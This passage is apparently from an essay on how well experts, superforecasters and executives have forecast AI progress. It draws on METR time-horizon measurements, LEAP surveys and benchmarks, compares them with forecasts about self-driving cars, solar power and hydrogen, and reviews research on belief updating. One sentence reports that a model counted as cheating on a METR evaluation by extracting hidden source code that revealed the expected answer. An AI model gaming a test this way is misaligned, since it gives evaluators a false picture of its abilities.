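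There is also a good argument for revising forecasts slowly, because the question concerns AI's effect on society, and a model can do much better on tests without changing society much. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. The comparison implies 80% time horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, against an estimated 26.7 hours on benchmark tasks. Naam also discusses objections, including that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even so, someone who expects such a gap has good reason to revise a 2040 forecast by less than the benchmark scores alone would suggest.

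### A forecast nearly overtaken during the survey

Respondents to the same survey forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

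The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's old trend, although the record had recently been growing much faster. They expected even slower growth after 2026, with the median expert forecasting a horizon of eight hours in 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, which implied one doubling roughly every two and a half to three years. Superforecasters expected a horizon of eight hours in 2028, and the public expected it in 2037.

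In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra made a similar forecast, predicting that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she considered this much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), because the record had already risen from about five hours to about twelve, although the new measurement was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Her article appeared more than six weeks before LEAP's survey opened.

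The starting figure of 1.5 hours may also have misled panellists, because it was only the longest horizon METR had published, and longer ones may have existed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and that METR skips some models. In May, METR still had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Todd dates the three-hour horizon to April, so the median expert's forecast for December may have roughly matched what a model could already do.

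The current record is harder to determine. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. On one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results that included newer models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the most recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

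If a working week is the 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, the 80% horizon is probably about seven hours. This assumes the same ratio between the two as for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is for 1 September and is inferred from an index of benchmark scores rather than measured directly. Both estimates are at least twice the experts' forecast for the end of 2026. If Naam's is right, AI passed eight hours about four years before the median expert expected.

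The exact lengths are uncertain partly because METR has to estimate how long people need for each task. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The panel's error about the pace of growth is therefore more certain than any single figure in hours, because an error in the human times would affect both the 1.5 hours panellists started from and the later results.

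### Programming and revenue

In November and December 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%.

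However, a reader who commented on the institute's report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score meant solving five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The reader concluded that AI had improved less overall than the change in the record suggested. But a forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems out of 15, so the median expert expected the best model to solve only one more problem after another year. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

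Panellists also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd himself forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which he thinks may prove too high.

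### Did experts do better than superforecasters?

In October 2026 Todd compared how well several groups had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. When company leaders predicted something within six months, he writes, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

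LEAP's results only partly support this ranking. Superforecasters predicted slightly longer time horizons than experts did, and expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks two years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute finds that the two groups usually give similar answers, though experts tend to predict more progress when they disagree. The public's forecasts were lower than both groups' on time horizons and FrontierMath, which better supports its place near the bottom.

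The comparison with company leaders is weaker still. Panellists gave numerical answers to the same questions, whereas executives chose what to predict, often in interviews and without giving probabilities. People looking back may mainly remember the bold predictions that came close. Todd was also on the panel and graded his own forecasts, though not leniently. Of the five he scored, three results fell within his ranges, and the other two forecasts predicted much slower progress than occurred.

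The choice of period matters most. When progress is faster than nearly everyone expected, the most optimistic group will look the most accurate, whether it understood AI better or is just always optimistic. To tell which, Todd's comparison would have to include a period when AI progressed more slowly than people expected.

### Forecasting events or forecasting votes

Some LEAP questions ask panellists to predict what panellists will say in the future, which led to a dispute soon after the institute published its first results in November 2025. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. It then announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, as if the question had been how likely that scenario was.

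The blogger titotal set out the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert thinks that 80% of panellists would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. If she expects nobody to choose it otherwise, an answer of 23% means that she gives rapid progress a 29% chance, since 0.29 × 80% ≈ 23%. If she expects 20% of panellists to choose it even when progress is not rapid, the same answer means a chance of only 5%:

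0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report and its forum post to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction couldn't supply the missing probabilities, because the survey hadn't asked for them. Titotal also suspected that many respondents had misread the long, complicated question. A member of LEAP's team replied that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand it.

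Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had a different complaint about the fifth wave. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's blog post called superforecasters "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability and left out reservations in the full report. The company has a commercial interest in how that ability is judged, but readers of LEAP's summaries have good reason to check the original questions.

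In the spring 2026 survey, panellists also estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree in a vote that AGI existed. The definition required a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by around 2057. LEAP had not asked this question before, so the answers can't show whether experts had come to expect AGI sooner.

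Two later survey waves were mainly about the effects of AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

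For many of the other questions, panellists gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in the tenth wave, which closed on 7 July, the median expert predicted an American life expectancy of 85 years in 2100 if progress was slow and 95 if it was rapid. Such forecasts show how much difference panellists think the speed of progress would make, but not whether they consider rapid progress more likely than they did before. Both waves closed before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September and METR reported faster progress at Anthropic in November, so they can't show how the panel responded to either.

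## Forecasts that ran ahead of events, and solar power as a comparison

Most of the cases so far are famous for having surprised people, so they are not a fair sample. A fairer test checks all the forecasts that people wrote down in advance, including those for things that never happened.

AI Impacts made such a list in 2016, when it first asked researchers about 32 tasks. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median respondent's date for each task with what AI had done by 2023. (These medians differ from the pooled dates given earlier: for the school essay, 2023 instead of 2026.) The result depends entirely on how one picks the tasks:

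| Tasks chosen | Number | Done well before the forecast date | Done within a year of it | Not done by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those AI had done by 2023 | 11 | 6 | 5 | |
| Those forecast for 2023 or earlier | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The same five tasks appear in both rows. Researchers would seem too pessimistic if judged only by AI's achievements, and too optimistic if judged only by expired deadlines. Considering both, Alexander finds no consistent bias in the 2016 answers.

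That verdict was provisional, because AI had not yet done the other 15 tasks and their forecast dates had not arrived. At least one of those forecasts has since turned out to be far too late. The median respondent expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came 40 years earlier.

For the 2022 survey, Alexander counts nine tasks that AI did earlier than respondents expected and none that it did later. This imbalance is partly automatic, because the earliest forecast date for any task was 2024, so no forecast could have proved too early by 2023. But eight of the nine results fell outside the respondents' 90% ranges, which is harder to excuse.

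### Driverless cars

In the mid-2010s, many people in the car and technology industries expected driverless cars within about five years. Rinehart (2024), Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* and *Where’s My Self-Driving Car?* (2021) look back on some of their forecasts:

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2013 | Tesla will make self-driving cars | 2016 |
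| Wang Jin, Baidu | 2015 | Baidu will sell driverless cars in China | 2020 |
| Anthony Foxx, US transport secretary | 2016 | Fully autonomous cars everywhere | 2021 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Autonomous cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | A Tesla without steering wheel or pedals | about 2021 |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that 18 of them were due by the end of 2025 and that none had come true.

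Most of these people had cars, rides or shares to sell, and they were not a defined group of experts. Others were more careful. Around 2016, Fortune found predictions for fully autonomous cars ranging from the following year to 2050. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said that nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive itself in all conditions, according to Quartz's *The past, present, and future of self-driving cars*. The record therefore shows that the most prominent forecasts were wrong, but it doesn't show what the median specialist believed.

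Much of the industry backed away from its forecasts before the deadlines arrived. Ford had promised to mass-produce cars without steering wheels by 2021, but in April 2019 its chief executive, Jim Hackett, said the company had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles" (The Ringer, 2019). Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, had hoped his son would never need a driving licence. By 2019 he ran a start-up, Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit in December 2020 (Pushing Pixels, *Hindsight 2021*, 2021). General Motors kept its unit, Cruise, going until 2024. Musk mostly replaced expired forecasts with new ones. In October 2025 he said Tesla's taxi service in Austin would grow to 500 cars that year, and a month later he expected it to double, which would have meant about 60.

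By then a driverless taxi service did exist. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was giving 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026, according to FutureSearch. In January 2026, Brooks thought it likely to reach ten cities during the year. By September it was in 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, Waymo opened the service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (*From the road*, 2026).

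How wrong the forecasts were depends on which milestone they are judged against. Lyft's forecast is already more than five years too early. Another possible milestone is a driverless taxi that takes passengers where they want to go in part of a big American city. Brooks agrees that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like one by the start of 2025. By that measure, someone who expected it in 2021 was about three years too early, while Brooks, who said in 2018 that it would not happen before 2032, was about eight years too late.

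Brooks doesn't fully concede the point, because Waymo's cars get help from remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that the staff fell behind and the waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks says robot taxis are believed to need help every few miles, but state data show a much lower rate in California. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles, though this may leave out help given to moving cars.

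Growth has also been uneven. Waymo's weekly rides in California were 50% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, but only about 8% above their April peak. Its cars drove nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger. In November, California's regulator banned Waymo from freeways after its cars entered construction zones, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). It had resumed them only at the end of July, after an earlier pause of more than two months.

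### Radiologists and robots

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. It also cites a projection that the supply of radiologists will grow by another 25.7% by 2055 and still fall short of demand.

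The advice was clearly bad, but the number of radiologists is a poor test of the forecast behind it. Hinton had predicted what software could do with an image, but hospitals also need people to perform procedures, discuss cases with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. American regulators have cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology, so hospitals were adopting the technology and hiring radiologists at the same time. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

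AI Forecast Ledger's score of one hit in five settled forecasts is weak evidence about experts in general, because the site deliberately collects "the loudest" predictions. Even the one hit is odd, because the site credits Yudkowsky with predicting Olympiad gold by 2025 when he had given it a chance of "at least 16%".

Robotics is closer to a clear case of researchers themselves being too optimistic. In 2016 the median respondent expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021. In 2022 the median date was 2027, so the expected wait was still about five years. The median date for a robot that could beat the best humans over five kilometres moved from 2026 to 2032, which kept it ten years away. Respondents apparently saw that their first dates were too early but did not conclude that the tasks were harder than they had thought.

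Executives are again more optimistic than researchers. The head of one company that makes humanoid robots expects them to be in 10% of American homes by 2030. Brooks, whose company sold thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories, replies that the plans for home robots all depended on a person operating them remotely. He predicts that the robots' hands will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. His record on Waymo is a reason to treat that prediction as uncertain.

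### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a cleaner comparison, because in 2022 the same people answered a fixed list of questions about AI and climate technology. They underestimated AI's benchmark scores, but their climate forecasts for 2024 missed in the other direction, as figures from the Forecasting Research Institute show:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
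|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected 60 times as much carbon capture as there was, and the superforecasters 32 times as much, so these forecasters did not underestimate all new technology. The table also weakens the case for preferring experts to superforecasters. In both fields the experts, who were different people in each, expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, as one would expect if specialists tend to be optimistic about their own subject.

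### The first AI forecasts

AI's founders made some of the most over-optimistic forecasts in the field's history. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many of them to their original sources, dates the peak of the optimism to 1956–1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off explosive growth in science in about 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved 16 years later in only eight years, so he had come to think the problem was harder.

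Some of the best-known quotations are misleading. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had many other errors, including the name of the robot it was about.

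A 1972 survey suggests that ordinary researchers were more cautious. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. If the middle group's answers were evenly spread, the median forecast was around 2014, two decades after Good's date.

By the mid-1970s, most researchers had recognised how hard the problem was, and governments had cut some of their funding. Researchers became reluctant to name dates. A later search found only three published forecasts of human-level AI from individuals between 1971 and 1992. The boom of the 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. In 1984, senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter". Researchers had taken about 15 years to abandon their early optimism, and the experience affected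 what they were willing to say for much longer.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 dated predictions and found that people most often placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead. They also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions resembled everyone else's, because they had misread a spreadsheet column, as Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so they counted some people as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. In Armstrong's revised figures, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

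The collection is also a poor sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions in an edited version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and one blogger's interviews. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares the volunteered predictions with surveys of similar people and finds that the survey dates are roughly a decade later. People with exciting opinions are more likely to publish them. This could explain much of the contrast between the founders of AI and the researchers surveyed in 1972, and probably some of the contrast between car executives and Gill Pratt.

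### Solar power

Outside AI, the best-known forecasts that repeatedly turned out too low are those for solar power. Every year the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes the *World Energy Outlook*, with scenarios for each source of energy. The 2009 edition projected 244 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide in 2030, but the world passed that level in 2016, about 14 years early. The 2010 edition projected 180 gigawatts in 2024, a level reached around the beginning of 2015, about nine years early.

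Later editions repeated the mistake from a higher starting point. Through most of the 2010s, the main scenario assumed that yearly installations would stay roughly at the latest year's level. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra made this pattern famous by drawing all the editions on one chart. Actual yearly installations rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 50 in 2015, more than 100 in 2019 and more than 400 in 2023. After a few editions, the upward revisions were clearly predictable drift.

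The IEA replies that its scenarios are not predictions. Its main scenario describes what would happen under policies that governments have already adopted or announced, and governments kept adding new ones. This is a fair answer to the charge of bad forecasting, since the agency had not claimed to make a forecast. But the scenario was less useful to readers who wanted to know what would happen, because it deliberately left out the new policies they could reasonably expect.

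New policies also cannot explain the whole gap, because energy models underestimated how quickly solar power would become cheaper. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 model projections for the years 2010 to 2020. On average, the models projected that costs would fall by 2.6% a year, and none projected more than 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual decline leaves costs at 77% of their starting level, while a 15% annual decline leaves them at 20%.

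Wright's law, a very simple rule, would have done better. It holds that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles. If the percentage is 20, roughly the figure for solar panels, five doublings cut the cost to 0.8⁵, or about a third, of what it was. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested several such rules on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, slightly better than those from assuming a constant yearly percentage decline. But solar power is itself a famous surprise, and someone who used it as the model for all energy technology in 2022 would have expected too much of hydrogen.

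### What separates the two groups

The 2016 survey only weakly supports the idea that experts underestimate software and overestimate machines that work in the physical world. Of the six tasks that were overdue in 2023, only laundry was physical. The others were translation, telephone banking, and three kinds of computer game, including *Angry Birds*, which respondents to both surveys expected AI to master sooner than almost anything else. Solar panels are as physical as carbon-capture plants, but factories make them in vast numbers, so manufacturers get many more chances to improve them.

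Reliability explains more. Suppose an AI system solves a certain kind of hard problem in only one attempt out of 100, and a computer can check the answers. In 500 attempts, its chance of at least one correct solution is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

By the same calculation, a driverless car that makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 100 has a 99.3% chance of making at least one such mistake in 500 trips. Being right 99% of the time is therefore not enough for the car, although the mathematical system can succeed while failing on nearly every attempt. In Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?*, Jaguar Land Rover's head of engineering, Nick Rogers, expected to get 80% of the way "very, very quickly" but thought the rest would take longer, because the only acceptable number of accidents was zero.

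Forecasts of how widely a technology will be used also have to account for decisions that have little to do with what it can do. Brooks notes that fully electric cars made up less than 8.5% of American car sales in the first three quarters of 2025, but 89% of Norway's in 2024, largely because Norway taxes petrol cars heavily. Use can also exceed expectations. AI companies' revenue in 2025 far exceeded the AI Digest forecast, and customers could start paying for a chatbot without waiting for a regulator's approval or a new factory.

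## Why expert forecasts move slowly

Experts were late to expect high scores on the MATH benchmark and proofs of famous conjectures, but they expected laundry robots and cheap hydrogen too soon. A general reluctance to believe in progress would explain only the late forecasts. More specifically, experts may not have heard the latest news or may give it too little weight, and some may keep their conclusions to themselves. Some forecasters may also have done nothing wrong and look slow only in hindsight.

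### Old information

Some people forecast from knowledge that is months or years old. Economists can estimate how many, because professional forecasters have predicted inflation and growth every quarter for decades. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compare each revision of the average forecast with the error that remains afterwards:

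forecast error = a + b × latest revision

The error is the outcome minus the new forecast. If forecasters use all the news at once, their latest revision doesn't help predict the error, and b is zero. If b is above zero, outcomes tend to be higher than forecast after an upward revision and lower after a downward one. The consensus has then moved in the right direction but not far enough, so its remaining drift is predictable and can be measured.

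The value of b can be turned into a share of people. Suppose a share s of forecasters repeat last quarter's number while everyone else switches to the best available forecast. The average covers 1 − s of the distance to the best forecast, and s of the distance remains. So b = s / (1 − s), which rearranges to

s = b / (1 + b)

For example, if everyone expects inflation of 2% and 60% of forecasters miss news that justifies 4%, the average forecast rises only to 2.8%. That is a revision of 0.8 points, and the average is still 1.2 points too low. Dividing the remaining error by the revision gives b = 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5. The share of forecasters who missed the news is then b / (1 + b) = 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%.

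For American inflation, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at about 1.2, which means that 55% of forecasters fail to update in a given quarter. If they are a random group each quarter, 30% of forecasters still haven't taken in a piece of news after two quarters, and 9% haven't after a year. The average forecast therefore makes more than half of its eventual change by the second survey. Across 13 economic quantities, b averaged about 0.7, which means that 41% fail to update each quarter.

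This is not literally true of professional forecasters. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) estimate b at 1.41 for the same measure of inflation, which implies that 59% of forecasters did not update. But in an average quarter, only 5% left their forecast unchanged. Since nearly everyone revises, each forecaster must be noticing some of the news and overlooking the rest.

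Bordalo and colleagues also ran the test on individual forecasters and found nearly the opposite. They studied 22 series of forecasts for quantities such as output, unemployment and interest rates. The average forecast moved too little in 17 of them, though the effect was statistically clear in only nine. Individual forecasters moved too much in 14, and the effect was statistically clear in eight.

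A consensus forecast can move too slowly even when each forecaster overreacts to new information, so a slow consensus doesn't prove that its members are stubborn. Suppose each forecaster sees a private signal of how much output will change, and the signals are so noisy that forecasters should revise by only 30% of what they see, but everyone revises by 45%. A forecaster whose signal is +20 should then revise by 6 but revises by 9. If the true change is +10, the noise cancels out across the group and the average signal is +10, but the average forecast moves by only 4.5. The consensus moves too little because each forecaster responds only to their own signal and doesn't see anyone else's.

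Economists still dispute the details. Jeff Fuhrer of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston finds that individual forecasters also revise too gradually. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* argues that forecasters' systematic errors change over time. If so, a single value of b may mix periods when the consensus was slow with periods when it wasn't.

Nobody can run the test properly on AI forecasts yet. It needs many quantities that the same group has forecast at least twice before the outcome, and LEAP has so far repeated only one question, which is about 2040. The closest available case is Hypermind's forecast of the MATH score for June 2023, which rose from 21% to 64.1% and was still 5.5 points too low. The remaining error was 0.13 times the revision, the ratio expected if 11% of the forecasters had not updated. One question is too few to estimate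 b, but the result is consistent with a participant's suspicion that some of the entries were left over from the year before.

In 2022 many superforecasters apparently made their first forecasts for the MATH benchmark without knowing that Google's Minerva had already exceeded the scores they predicted. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar impression. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would reach certain results, including outperforming the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 could match a top team by April 2025, so their forecasts were at least five years too late.

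According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI achieved the result in the months after the participants answered, so they hadn't overlooked a published finding. They misjudged how close the models of the day already were to achieving it. The organisers had chosen the experts for their knowledge of biology, and some may have had little recent experience of AI.

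Unfamiliarity with AI can't fully explain why expert forecasts move slowly. According to Epoch AI, AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely but gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for biological and similar capabilities from medium to high in 2025. OpenAI did raise it that year.

Better information about test scores would not have prevented every error either. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work. The chatbots helped less than most of the forecasters had expected. People who correct their view of a model's performance on written tests may easily become too optimistic about its practical use.

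### Strong evidence, small revisions

Forecasters can know about a result and still adjust their forecasts too little. In experiments, people usually judge correctly whether news should raise or lower their estimate, but they are much worse at judging by how much.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people a playing card from one of two decks. One deck had more diamonds, the other had more spades, and a computer was equally likely to pick either. Participants knew how many cards of each suit were in each deck, and had to give the probability that the card came from a particular deck. If one deck is 95% diamonds and the other is 5%, a diamond has a 95% chance of having come from the first deck. If the decks are 51% and 49% diamonds, the right answer is 51%.

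Augenblick and colleagues measured the strength of a card by how far it should move the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, people treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as about two-thirds as strong as it was. On the curve fitted to their answers, people say about 52% when the correct answer is 51%, and about 88% when it is 95%. They switched from overreacting to underreacting when the correct answer was around 64%. Earlier experiments had mostly used stronger evidence, which helps explain why psychologists had long thought that people nearly always underreact.

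Augenblick and colleagues argue that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence because they are unsure how strong the evidence is. Someone who can't tell whether a piece of evidence is weak or strong will treat it as moderately strong.

Card decks differ greatly from technology forecasting, so the researchers repeated the test with 500 basketball fans, who estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. A basket that gives a team the lead matters far more in the last quarter than in the first. The fans knew this, but they still overreacted to early baskets and underreacted to late ones. The same pattern appeared in betting-market prices for about 260,000 sporting events and in about 20 years of stock-index option prices. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and tended to move too little near the end.

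Underreacting to new evidence can have a large effect on a forecast. Suppose an expert gives a milestone a 10% chance and then sees a result that is 20 times as likely if the milestone is coming as if it isn't. The odds should rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%. If the expert treats the result as only two-thirds as strong on the logarithmic scale, the odds are multiplied by just 7.4, and the probability is 45%. Later news will probably close the gap, and to outsiders this will look like slow learning.

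People also fail to recognise that two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence, as Piccione and Rubinstein point out in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and two independent signs each multiply its odds by ten. Either sign alone raises the chance to about 9%, but both together raise it to about 50%. If half the members of a panel have seen one sign and half have seen the other, they all answer 9%, so the median is 9%, although together they have enough evidence for 50%.

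A change in the speed of progress is hard to judge because the evidence arrives a piece at a time and the change may never come. Massey and Wu (2005) studied this problem with an experiment in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. A computer drew coloured balls from a mostly red urn, and before each draw it might switch permanently to a mostly blue one. The 40 participants knew the chance of a switch before each draw (2%, 5%, 10% or 20%) and the proportion of balls in each urn that were its main colour (60%, 75% or 90%). After each of ten balls, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

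The same blue ball can mean very different things. If the urns are 90% pure and the chance of a switch is 20%, a blue ball on the first draw makes it 69% likely that the switch has happened:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

With urns that are 60% pure and a 2% chance of a switch, drawing one ball of the other color raises the probability that a switch has happened to only 3%. Massey and Wu expected people to pay attention mainly to the ball and too little to the urns and the switching rate, a tendency they call "system neglect".

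Participants moved too little after blue balls in 11 of the 12 combinations. The shortfall was largest with the purest urns and the most frequent switching, where a typical blue ball justified a rise of 23 points but the actual rise was 12. In the noisiest and most stable combination, the justified rise was 5.6 points and the actual rise was 2.2. That shortfall is slightly larger as a proportion, so the raw gaps exaggerate the difference between the conditions. But fitting a model to all the answers confirmed that people took too little account of both the urns and the switching rate. Although they learned the true answer after every round, this neglect became milder after the first few rounds but did not disappear. A later brain-imaging study with the same main title, *Detecting Regime Shifts*, found that people underreacted to precise signals in changeable conditions and overreacted to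 noisy signals in stable ones.

If the pace of AI progress changes often and the best tests of it are precise, Massey and Wu's finding implies that forecasters will be slow to react. The 2018 round of the protein-structure contest looks like an example. Specialists accepted its precise scores but treated them as a one-time step rather than a change of pace. However, unlike Massey and Wu's participants, they had no way of knowing how often such changes happen, so it is harder to say that they reacted too little.

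Another reason not to rely too heavily on the laboratory evidence is that people sometimes overreact to new information. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) finds that people given the same information underreact when they infer a hidden state, such as which urn is in use, but overreact when they revise a forecast of a future outcome. Most questions in AI surveys are about future outcomes. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) likewise predicts overreaction when the situation is complex and the signals are noisy, which fairly describes most AI news.

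With AI, too, forecasters seem to have reacted too little in some cases and too much in others. A few weeks after AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, LEAP's median forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem was still close to what the prize's history would suggest without AI, which looks like a weak response to strong evidence. But when METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates a long way within days, on evidence that outsiders could barely check.

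### Reading the scale wrongly

People who have heard the news and take it seriously can still extend a trend incorrectly. One common mistake is exponential growth bias, the tendency to project constant percentage growth as a straight line. If a quantity doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. Someone who has just watched it rise from one to two may expect three next and then four.

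LEAP's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon look much like a straight-line extrapolation. The record rose from 25 minutes in early August 2025 to 90 minutes when the spring 2026 survey opened, or by just under eight minutes a month. At that rate, it would reach eight hours in mid-2030, and the median expert forecast eight hours for 2030. If the record instead kept growing by the same percentage each month, it would reach eight hours by about March 2027.

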